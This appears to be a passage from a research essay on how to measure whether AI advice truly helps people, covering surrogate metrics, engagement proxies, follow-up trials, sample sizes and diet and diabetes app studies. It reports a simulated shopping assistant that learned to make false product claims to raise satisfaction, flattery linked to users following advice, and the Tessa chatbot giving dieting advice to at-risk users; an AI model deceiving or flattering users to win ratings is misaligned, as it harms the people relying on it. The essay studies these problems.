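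A short-term measure can mislead when the people it improves for aren't the people whose long-term outcome depends on it. Suppose an assistant makes two-thirds of its users one point calmer and the remaining third one point less calm. Suppose also that each point of calm improves sleep by one point, but only in that remaining third. On average, the assistant makes people calmer by a third of a point, and calm improves sleep. Yet the assistant makes sleep worse, because it reduces calm in the only people whose sleep depends on it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes the general point that a treatment can improve the measure, and the measure can improve the outcome, while the treatment still harms the outcome. So a causal link between measure and outcome isn't enough to show that an assistant that improves the measure also improves the outcome.

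The link can also change once a company starts to exploit it. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were probably interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. But a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people who have no such interest. Similarly, ratings could be a reasonable guide to the quality of advice while nobody is trying to raise them, but a much worse one after a company has trained its assistant to get high ratings.

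### What online platforms have learned from long experiments

Companies that run websites and apps face this problem constantly, because their experiments usually last days or weeks but they care about results over months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Most did not think it was common for an effect to change direction over time. At Netflix, for example, researchers would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months in 95 percent of 200 experiments.

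This is an argument against assuming that short-term measures are usually wrong. But the long-term outcomes in this work are mostly continued use and revenue. The Netflix figure suggests that two weeks of data predict two-month results on what the company cares about. It doesn't show that doing well at either point is good for the viewer.

The exceptions are also more relevant to advice than the rule is. Reversals were more common when companies changed how much weight they gave to content quality. Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it exceeded that of the comparison group.

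Sigerson and colleagues also describe two ways teams can misjudge a short-term measure. A team might notice that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and start sending a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity would rise, but it would no longer predict day-60 activity as it did before. Teams also tend to stop experiments that look bad early on, so they have little evidence about whether bad early results predict bad later ones. An assistant that asked its users to do more of the work might look bad in its first two weeks, and if the company stopped the experiment then, it would never find out whether the assistant helped them.

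The participants broadly agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments. A few can be enough to check an index, but building one from experiments alone takes many more.

### What behavior reveals when people's choices are inconsistent

A company might hope to avoid these difficulties by watching what people do instead of asking them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) drops the assumption, common in economics, that people's choices reveal what they want. It models a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. Each user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and the model treats the deliberate side's judgment as what the user really wants. The deliberate side decides whether to open the app, but the impulsive side can then keep the user there after the deliberate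 side would have left.

A simplified version for a chat assistant shows what follows. Each useful exchange is worth v to the user, and every exchange, useful or not, costs w, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. After each useful exchange, there is a probability q that the next one will be useful too. Once the conversation has stopped being useful, impulse carries the user into another exchange with probability p each time. On average, the conversation then has 1/(1 − q) useful exchanges and p/(1 − p) useless ones, so

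length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − w)/(1 − q) − wp/(1 − p)

Let v be 3 and w be 1. If q is 0.75 and p is 0.5, the average conversation has four useful exchanges and one useless one, with a net value of 7. If q is 0.5 and p is 0.75, it has two useful exchanges and three useless ones, with a net value of 1. Both conversations last five exchanges, so a company that sees only their length can't tell them apart.

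If the company makes the less useful assistant harder to stop using, so that p rises to 0.8, conversations grow to six exchanges and their net value falls to zero. Any further increase in p makes the app a net loss for the user, and a user who expects this will stop opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same pattern in their fuller model, in which changes to a platform can raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit.

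In this model, people who keep coming back must expect to gain something overall, but the length of their conversations doesn't show how much. Longer conversations are a good sign if the company has made its answers more useful, but a bad one if it has made them harder to resist. The company may know which it was trying to do, but it can't tell from the length of the conversations whether it succeeded.

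Even the conclusion about returning users depends on people opening the app after calm reflection, and the man who asks for the fourth time whether his email was rude probably hasn't reflected calmly. A person's deliberate side can also be wrong about their interests. The woman with the credit cards might calmly decide on a car loan because she has misunderstood what her cards cost her.

### Two tests of approval

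Education allows an unusually clean test of whether people's approval tracks what they gain. In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues randomly split introductory physics students at Harvard into two groups. For one topic, one group worked through problems together while the other heard a polished lecture on the same material. The groups then swapped for a second topic. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a multiple-choice test.

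Students scored about half a standard deviation higher after active classes than after lectures, but they rated their own learning about half a standard deviation lower. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the lower ratings partly to the extra effort of active classes, which students seem to have taken as a sign that they were learning badly. A university that chose teaching methods by these ratings would have picked lectures.

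Since every student experienced both kinds of class, differences between the students can't easily explain the result. But it comes from single class meetings at a very selective university, with a test straight afterward. The feeling of learning may still be useful for comparing two lectures, which take similar effort. That feeling is most likely to mislead when one option makes people work harder, as is the case when a company decides whether an assistant should hold back help.

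Evidence from everyday advice is much less direct. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) studied conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. It looked for "disempowerment potential", which meant that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgments that were not really their own, or with actions that did not fit their values. A language model classified the conversations, and more than 95 percent of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of each type occurred less than once in a thousand. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some type.

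The researchers also examined a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three types got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when the conversation contained signs that users had acted against their values or accepted a judgment that was not their own. Some users, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant drafted and later said it didn't sound like them. These low ratings may not show that people rate advice more accurately once they have seen the results, because the researchers identified these cases partly from expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally give lower ratings. Where users had apparently come to believe something false, the share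 of thumbs-up was above average. Asking people again a month later might therefore identify messages they regret sending, but it would probably miss false beliefs they still hold.

The study can't show that approval caused any harm, or that users would have preferred a different answer. Users rated whole conversations and saw no alternatives. The effect on training may also be smaller than the thumbs ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues took 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. This didn't much change how common disempowering answers were.

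Deslauriers and colleagues could tell from test scores that students' feelings had misled them. Sharma and colleagues had only the conversations, so they had to look for regret in what people typed. Education researchers have also checked test scores against later life, as in the study that linked American children's school records to their later earnings. As long as scores and earnings remain related in the same way, other researchers can use test scores with some confidence instead of waiting for children to grow up.

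Few people have done anything similar for advice. Anderson and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did or helped with the problem. Exceptions include a British trial that followed up with people after an AI gave them personal advice. But before a company can use ratings, calm or conversation length as a surrogate in one of these areas, someone has to measure the outcome at least once, in an experiment that compares different versions of the assistant. Such an experiment would be slow and expensive. Researchers would know roughly what to measure for the man who wants to lose weight before the wedding, but someone would first have to define a good outcome for the woman writing to her sister.

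## Measuring results after the conversation when there is no exam

People who ask an assistant for advice don't take an exam on it, but researchers can ask them some weeks later how they are doing. If the researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of conversation, differences in the answers can show what the conversation changed. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the trial, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025, and 2,190 of them answered a second round of questions two to three weeks later.

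The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions of about equal size. In eight of them, people chose health, careers or relationships and discussed a problem of their own. These eight conditions covered every combination of three optional features in the model's instructions (2 × 2 × 2), which were an emphasis on safety, a request for concrete advice, and the person's details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth condition, people talked about a hobby or interest.

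This *factorial design* runs three experiments on one set of people. The researchers could measure the effect of the personal details by comparing the roughly 1,000 people whose model had them with the 1,000 whose model didn't, because the other two features were equally common in both groups.

Among people who had discussed a problem (the advice group), 75.6 percent said at the follow-up that they had acted on GPT-4o's advice. GPT-4o also gave advice about hobbies, and 59.5 percent of the hobby group said they had acted on it. Right after the conversation, the advice group's change in well-being was 0.09 points worse than the hobby group's (95 percent interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, it was 0.02 points worse (−0.07 to 0.04). The scoring method usually makes one point equal to about one standard deviation, so these differences are small.

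Giving the model personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent and well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 points. Even with those details, people who got advice were no better off than people who had talked about hobbies.

### What changed in the larger version

In August 2026 the researchers released a revision that covers 6,474 people and adds two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 3 Pro. 山下 (2026) reports that the main results held in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, an article for the Japanese news site ITmedia. Between 74.6 and 79.3 percent of people who discussed a problem followed the advice. The hobby group's figure fell to 55.4 percent, so the gap widened from 16 percentage points to between 19 and 24. Two to three weeks later, well-being again did not differ meaningfully between the groups.

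The account of the first few minutes after the conversation changed more. In the 2025 abstract, advice temporarily reduced well-being. According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary on a Japanese personal website, well-being rose after both kinds of conversation and then returned to its starting level. Right after the conversation, the advice group had lower well-being than the hobby group. Both descriptions can be true, because the first compares the groups with each other and the second compares each group with its own starting point. But someone who read only the 2025 abstract might think the advice had upset people.

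The share of replies judged potentially harmful also rose, from 0.09 percent to 0.33 percent. A filter replaced these replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 73 of the 6,474 people would have seen at least one. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand for the 2025 figure, so the two percentages may not be directly comparable. In both versions, people talked to a chatbot with a safeguard that ordinary products may lack.

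### Choosing a scale and a delay

A follow-up needs a measure that the conversation could plausibly change. Luettgau and colleagues used ten questionnaires on topics including mood, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life. One was the WHO-5, five statements about how cheerful, calm and rested a person has felt over the past two weeks. The researchers combined each person's answers into one score using factor analysis, which estimates what a set of answers has in common.

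A combined score has less random error than a single questionnaire, and it stops researchers from picking whichever of ten results looks best. But it can hide a real change in one result by averaging it with others that didn't change. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of a well-being app called Flourish with 486 American students. The app helped with positive feelings such as calm but had no detectable effect on negative ones such as anxiety and anger. A researcher who measured only negative feelings would have concluded that the app didn't help.

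General well-being is also an imprecise measure of advice about one problem. The man who worries about his email might stop asking for reassurance and still answer questions about his job, his friends and his health much as he did before. It would help to ask him how many nights in the past week he lay awake over a message. StudentBench could detect the effect of an hour's tutoring partly because its test covered the skills the students had just practiced.

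A rating collected weeks later still doesn't measure benefit. At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and the difference was just as large in the hobby group. A company that asked this question only of people who had sought personal advice would probably have concluded that its advice worked.

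Expert opinion can also fail to predict lasting benefit. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI advice above the top-voted advice on Reddit, including on effectiveness. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. Yet GPT-4o was the model whose advice brought no lasting gain over a chat about hobbies.

The right time to measure results depends on how long the advice takes to work. If Luettgau and colleagues had stopped on the first day, they would have reported only that advice was worse for people than talking about hobbies. Waiting two or three weeks gave people time to act and let the mood of the conversation pass. Other advice needs longer, perhaps a year in the case of the dieter's health, but by then other events in his life will have made the effect of one conversation harder to detect. Following up both early and late costs more but shows whether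 an effect fades.

A follow-up resembles an unassisted test only if people are also managing without the assistant. A man who sleeps well only because an assistant reassures him every night will report good sleep at every follow-up. To learn whether he can sleep well without it, a researcher would have to ask after he had stopped using it for a week or two.

### Comparison groups and people who don't answer

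A study's comparison group determines which question it answers. Luettgau and colleagues had their comparison group discuss hobbies so that both groups would spend the same time with the same friendly chatbot, and any difference would come from discussing a personal problem. The Flourish trial compared students who had the app with students on a waiting list. That comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to install an app, but some of the benefit may come from getting attention or expecting to feel better.

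The UK trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (an effect of −0.10), and the difference was still there two weeks after they resumed using AI (−0.16).

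People in the longer group also met more people in person. Some said they had asked others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so few researchers would have thought to look for an effect on loneliness. A trial that compares two kinds of chatbot conversation could easily miss such an effect, because both groups would be spending the time with a chatbot. However, participants knew what they were giving up, which may have influenced their answers. The statistical evidence was also not especially strong (p = 0.03 and p = 0.02).

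Nearly every student takes a classroom exam, but people can ignore a follow-up email. Suppose two versions of an assistant are equally good, but 20 percent of the first version's users and 5 percent of the second's don't answer the email. If the missing people are half a standard deviation (SD) worse off than the average user, the first version will look 0.125 SD better than it is and the second only 0.026 SD better. The comparison will then show a false benefit of about 0.1 SD for the first version.

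Luettgau and colleagues paid people at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 an hour for the follow-up. About 95 percent came back, at similar rates in every condition. With 5 percent missing from each group, the missing people in one group would have to be, on average, two standard deviations worse off than those in the other to shift the comparison by 0.1 standard deviations.

Researchers can create a similar bias by analyzing only the people who used an assistant as intended. The Flourish researchers avoided this with an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, however little they used the app. The UK trial shows why this matters. At the follow-up, people who had followed the advice had gained 0.11 points more in well-being than people who hadn't, but the corresponding figure in the hobby group was 0.17. The difference therefore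 isn't good evidence that the advice worked. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to change something in their lives.

### How many people a study needs

Luettgau and colleagues did no formal calculation of how many people they needed, and went by the size of similar studies. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. At the 5 percent threshold, a result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 percent of studies to get a significant result, the true effect has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond that point. The 2 appears because both groups' averages are uncertain.

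Detecting a difference of 0.3 SD therefore takes about 174 people per group, while detecting one of 0.1 SD takes about 1,570, or nine times as many.

A baseline measure, meaning the same questionnaire before the conversation, can reduce these numbers a good deal. People differ in well-being to begin with, and those differences make the effect of a conversation harder to see. If the correlation between people's earlier and later scores is r, adjusting for the earlier score removes a share r² of the variance:

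n ≈ 15.7(1 − r²) / d²

| Correlation between baseline and follow-up | People per group to detect 0.3 SD | People per group to detect 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline measure | 174 | 1,570 |
| 0.5 | 131 | 1,177 |
| 0.7 | 89 | 801 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 298 |

How researchers use the baseline also matters. Luettgau and colleagues subtracted it from the later score, which multiplies the number of people needed by 2(1 − r) instead of 1 − r². When the correlation r is 0.9, these two factors are almost equal. When r is 0.3, subtracting the baseline requires 40 percent more people than ignoring it.

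In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) avoided that risk by adjusting for baseline scores. Their Google DeepMind trial tested the effects of personalizing a model. They aimed for 380 people per group, for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 SD. That is more than twice the 174 in the table because they wanted more power and used a stricter threshold to account for testing many outcomes.

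In the first version of the UK trial, only about 250 people talked about hobbies. Without baseline scores, the difference between that group and another would have had to be about 0.19 SD or more for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The interval at the follow-up was much narrower than that suggests, presumably because people's earlier scores predicted their later ones very well.

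### Harm that an average can hide

If advice makes nine people in ten better off by 0.1 SD and the tenth worse off by 0.9 SD, the average effect is zero. A study that measured only the average would miss the harm, however many people it recruited.

Researchers can instead count the people who got clearly worse. Luettgau and colleagues used two short screening questionnaires, one for depression and one for anxiety. They counted people whose scores crossed the threshold for likely illness, and people whose scores worsened by at least two points. Each happened to about 6 to 8 percent of people in each condition. The rates were about the same among people who had talked about their hobbies, so most of these people would probably have got worse anyway. Without that comparison group, the results might have looked like harm to one user in fourteen.

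This kind of count needs even more people than a comparison of averages. With about 250 people in the hobby group, the trial had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a rise from 7 to 10 percent. It would have needed about 2,900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 7 to 9 percent. Among a hundred million users, that rise would mean two million more people getting worse.

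Having some idea of who is at risk helps researchers plan a trial. The University of Oxford describes an audit of 810 conversations between nine AI models and simulated users with 30 different profiles. The models' safety depended strongly on the user's psychological situation, and trouble often built up gradually through replies that seemed supportive. These results can suggest which people a trial should recruit in larger numbers and analyze separately, perhaps including people who keep asking for reassurance, but they can't show how many real people come to harm because the users were simulated.

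### One conversation and many

The UK trial found no benefit, and this is informative because its interval at follow-up leaves room for only a small one. A single 20-minute conversation of this kind probably doesn't leave the average person noticeably better off than a chat about gardening two or three weeks later. The trial also shows that people may follow advice without benefiting from it.

A study of single sessions with the general public can't establish that AI advice is useless or that it is safe. It doesn't show what happens to people who consult an assistant every evening, and it includes few people in a crisis. Some participants may also have solved the problem they came with, even if their general well-being changed little.

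In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers made the model more or less eager to form a relationship by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity.

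In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful at any stage. A company relying on first-session ratings would have overestimated how much more engaging people would later find the relationship-seeking versions.

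People became more attached over the month. Sadness at the end of conversations averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew in every group, much of it in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. However, their sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

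In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people talked to a model about their relationships once a day for five days. One group's model remembered earlier sessions, a second group's had a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and a control group's had neither. Personalization had no detectable effect on how close people felt to the model or on whether they regretted sharing information. But repeated use alone raised closeness by 0.15 points per session across the groups, and perceived usefulness rose by 0.14.

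After the first session, people with personalized models were less inclined to take the advice than the control group, by 0.35 SD with the memory version and 0.41 SD with the profile version. The gap narrowed considerably over the week, so a one-day study would have overestimated the effect. It might also have led readers to wrongly attribute the memory version's result to memory, when that version had no earlier sessions to draw on. Its different instructions may explain the result.

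By the fifth day, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had before the study. In the profile group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Every group used a chatbot daily, so we can't rule out that comfort would have fallen without the chatbot, for instance because people were answering the same questions a second time. People answered the final questions right after the last session, so the changes may not have lasted.

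Longer use can bring a measurable benefit. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) tested an AI mental health app among 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress. Over six months, access to the app improved their mental health by 0.3 SD. The longer period may not be the main reason why their results differed from those of the British participants, because the Mexican women had more room to improve and had an app designed for mental health care.

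### Training on results that arrive late

Anderson and colleagues want companies to reward assistants for later results, such as less regret or steady progress toward a goal. The most direct way is to ask users weeks later how they are doing and use the answer to label the original conversation. But the answer depends on far more than that conversation, and even a good result doesn't show which of the assistant's replies helped. They call this a credit-assignment problem and warn that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful, which in practice means quick ratings.

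One label gives little information about which version of an assistant is better. If one version improves well-being by 0.1 SD more than another, a random user of the better version will be doing better than a random user of the other about 52.8 percent of the time. A company would need about 18 times as many comparisons to detect that difference as to detect the raters' 62 percent preference for agreeing answers in the earlier example.

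However, companies can use follow-ups to choose between a few versions of an assistant, or to decide how often it should disagree with people, rather than to judge single replies. Averaging the results over thousands of users answers the objection about noise, although training this way is slower and cruder than training on ratings.

A company could also follow up with a small sample of users, train a model to predict the later result from the conversation, and use its predictions to reward the assistant in other conversations. This is a version of the surrogate index and can fail for the same reasons. In an exploratory analysis of the UK trial, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice, and people who followed advice reported larger gains in well-being. A model trained on such records might learn to reward flattery, though the trial doesn't show that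 flattery helped anyone. To test whether it does, the company would have to vary the amount of flattery at random. It would also need new follow-ups after training, in case the assistant had learned to raise its predicted results without helping people.

*RLHS* (2025) simulates the likely consequences of an assistant's answer, so that feedback can take them into account without waiting for them to happen. The researchers trained a shopping assistant built on Llama-2-7b in a simulated marketplace. With immediate feedback, the assistant learned to make false claims, such as that a product had 8K resolution, and satisfaction rose while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. With simulated hindsight, the real benefit rose throughout training and ended above zero.

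Hindsight is easy to simulate in a shop because the product's resolution is known. To judge the message to the sister, a simulator would have to predict her reaction, and it might make the same mistakes as the assistant. A company could check the simulator against real follow-ups, but it would then need some people to report what happened.

Following up raises a privacy concern because it links a private conversation to someone's later health, debts or family life. Luettgau and colleagues stored conversations only in their own secure system and told participants so before they agreed to take part. Akbulut and colleagues let participants have their data permanently deleted after learning the study's purpose. A company could follow similar rules with a small group of paid volunteers, who would have to agree to the follow-up as well as the chat. It could also delete the conversations and keep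 only the later scores, which would be enough to compare two versions of an assistant but not to learn which replies had helped. If volunteers are less troubled than other users, an assistant trained on their results could serve the others badly.

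## Diet and money: recorded outcomes without a shared goal

Diet and money have some accepted standards, so they only partly fit the common argument that researchers can test tutoring but not advice about everyday life, because nobody has set standards for it. Governments publish dietary guidelines, and any clinic can weigh people and measure their blood sugar. Banks record exactly what their customers save and owe, and the law sets out what financial advisers must do for their clients. But no authority has settled how much pleasure, risk or present spending a person should give up to improve those numbers.

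The table puts the six questions about schooling to an organized diabetes prevention program and to two of the evening requests.

| Question | Diabetes prevention program | Losing five kilograms before a wedding | A car loan on top of card debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has someone else stated the goal? | Yes, a government agency | Partly: guidelines describe a healthy diet, but not whether to diet for a party | Partly: an adviser must fit the advice to her objectives, but she chooses them |
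| Can anyone measure progress without the assistant? | Yes, at a clinic | Yes, on any scale | Yes, from bank and card statements |
| Does the result come soon enough? | Within a year | Weeks for weight, years for health | A month for interest, decades for a pension |
| Can we tell what caused it? | Yes, in a randomized trial | Only if the company assigns versions at random | The same, and markets add luck |
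| Does an independent observer see it? | Yes, research staff | Usually not | The lenders do, but they profit from her borrowing |
| Who may set the terms? | The participant, by enrolling | The man himself | The woman herself |

There is plenty to measure in all three columns. But people join the program to reach its goal, while the man and the woman have only told an assistant what they want tonight.

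### A diabetes program that works like a course

People with prediabetes have blood sugar that is above normal but not high enough to be diabetes. Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomly referred 368 American adults with prediabetes and excess weight to one of two year-long programs. In one, human coaches taught a standard course remotely. In the other, people got an app called Sweetch and a connected bathroom scale, with no human coach.

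Sweetch, which isn't a chatbot, uses data such as people's weight, meals, location and calendar to choose reminders, and it learns from how they respond (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026, *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*).

The target came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). People could reach it by losing 5 percent of their weight, by losing 4 percent and exercising for at least 150 minutes a week, or by lowering their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months. The researchers also required HbA1c to stay below the diabetic range all year. In total, 31.7 percent of the app group and 31.9 percent of the coached group succeeded.

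The researchers decided beforehand to call the app "noninferior" if they could rule out a shortfall of 15 percentage points. That margin was lenient, since an app with little more than half the coaches' success rate could have passed, but the result ruled out a shortfall of more than 8.2 points.

Much of the resemblance to tutoring lies in the arrangements around the app. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial's protocol, under which staff explained the purpose and risks before anyone enrolled. Participants could turn off the app's notifications but couldn't choose how often they came. Trained staff weighed people and tested their blood, and wrist monitors recorded their activity for a week each month, so nobody could succeed just by giving the app favorable answers.

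But the final measurements came at the end of the 12-month program, when people still had the app. These measurements are therefore more like the Turkish students' practice scores than their exam scores. To find out whether people could keep the weight off without the app, the researchers would have had to weigh them again some months after taking it away.

The trial also had no group without a program. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports that the app reduced the risk of diabetes about as well as human-led programs do, but some participants would probably have reached the target without either. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes an earlier trial, Alive-PD, that compared an automated program with usual care. After six months, HbA1c had fallen by an average of 0.26 points with the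 program and 0.18 points with usual care. The CDC's benchmark counts a 0.2-point drop as success, so the usual-care group nearly met it on average.

The app may have succeeded partly because it was easy to start. About 93 percent of people referred to the app began using it, while 83 percent of those referred to a coach began the course. Assuming that everyone who reached the target had started their program, 34 percent of those who started the app reached it, compared with 39 percent of those who started with a coach. People chose whether to start, so this comparison isn't randomized and doesn't show that the coaches were better. But it suggests that an assistant could give somewhat weaker advice than human advisers and still match their overall results, because more people would start using it.

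Lalani and colleagues also found that the third of users who opened the app most often had 2.6 times the odds of reaching the target as the third who opened it least. This is weak evidence that a company can use engagement as a proxy for weight loss, because nobody assigned people to use the app more, and those who were already losing weight may have opened it more often because they enjoyed seeing their progress.

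### Coaching by language model

There is less evidence on diet advice from language models, and it is more mixed. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-week randomized trial, run in 2024, with 81 people who kept a daily food diary. One group had a chatbot that summarized their diaries in prewritten phrases. For a second group, a language model reworded those messages. A third group got the reworded messages and also had a model that offered comfort and suggestions when people described a struggle with eating.

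Before the trial, people in a separate test preferred the reworded messages about 65 percent of the time, and the researchers judged the counseling model's answers coherent and appropriate. In the trial, neither feature consistently improved diet, mood or use of the chatbot. Two of Li and colleagues' 33 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

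The trial was too small to show that the features were useless. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a simple comparison of two groups of about 27 people would reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. The researchers also used Llama 3 8B, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, and for safety reasons they didn't let it recommend meals, although users wanted it to. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how much a current model could help, but it does show that people can prefer a chatbot's wording without eating any better.

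When the model suggested that snacking can fuel the body, one participant felt that this could encourage a bad habit. Experts had annotated the examples used to train the model to comfort people. In other circumstances, the same remark might have been kind and useful.

Other results are more encouraging. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI could help you lose weight in the new year* (2026) describes a field experiment in which tailored generative AI lowered the body mass index of people in an online weight-loss program. People with less education and less knowledge of nutrition benefited most, according to MIT Sloan. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* cites an analysis of 19 trials in which chatbots, not all of them language models, produced small to moderate improvements in diet quality and physical activity. On diabetes prevention, *AI-Driven Lifestyle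 Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* found only two small studies of conversational chatbots, which mostly examined engagement and whether people found the chatbots useful.

A company that wants faster results might instead have experts score the advice against dietary guidelines, which can catch bad advice before anyone follows it. In one such test, experts found that the agreement between ChatGPT's diet plans and clinical guidelines ranged from 55.5 percent for muscle loss to 73.3 percent for fatty liver disease. *Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools* found that models gave people with type 2 diabetes much the same diet whoever they were, and didn't ask for missing details. But as with the teaching rules in StudentBench, following the guidelines more closely doesn't guarantee a better result, because the man with the wedding might still give up a perfect plan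 after four days.

### Ordinary advice for the wrong people

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, once offered a chatbot called Tessa to help people with their body image. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of Tessa in 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. The women who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list.

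In May 2023, an activist who had had an eating disorder reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice, including counting calories and weighing herself regularly. The charity took the chatbot down within days. Kate Wells of NPR reported in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that the company that ran Tessa had added generative AI to a program that originally gave only prewritten replies. The charity said that nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have agreed.

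Many doctors would give similar advice to an overweight patient, and much of it would suit the man with the wedding, but it could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A company that judged Tessa by its users' weight loss would have counted the harm as a success, even if it had measured their weight accurately.

Abusamaan and colleagues avoided this problem in their diabetes trial by excluding anyone with a diagnosed eating disorder, as well as pregnant women and people with several other conditions. A general-purpose assistant is open to anyone. It could ask a few questions before helping with a diet, but some people with an eating disorder have never been diagnosed, and some would hide it to get the meal plan. The earlier trial of Tessa couldn't have settled the matter either, because the program had changed since it was tested.

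### When lower blood sugar came with more deaths

Even a sound measure, used with the right people, may fail if it is pushed too far. Doctors once had good reason to think that patients with type 2 diabetes should lower their HbA1c as far as they realistically could. *The glucose triad and its role in comprehensive glycaemic control* reports that a large British study linked lower values to fewer complications, with the lowest risk below 6 percent.

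The American ACCORD trial tested this. It randomly assigned 10,251 patients, with an average age of 62, to standard or intensive treatment. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c of 7.0 to 7.9 percent in the standard group and below 6 percent in the intensive group, where every patient took at least two drugs to lower blood sugar. NEJM Clinician reports averages of 7.5 and 6.4 percent, so the intensive treatment clearly improved the marker.

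But 257 patients in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group, or about 5 in every 100 instead of 4. Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths taken together were slightly less common with intensive treatment, but the difference could have been due to chance. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years instead of the planned 5.6.

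The reason for the extra deaths remains unclear. Intensive treatment caused more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar and more weight gain, but the researchers could not attribute the deaths to either of these or to a particular drug. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* adjusts for patients who switched treatment and concludes instead that intensive treatment reduced deaths. Such adjustments depend on assumptions about the patients who switched, so the original comparison, which relies on random assignment, still seems more reliable.

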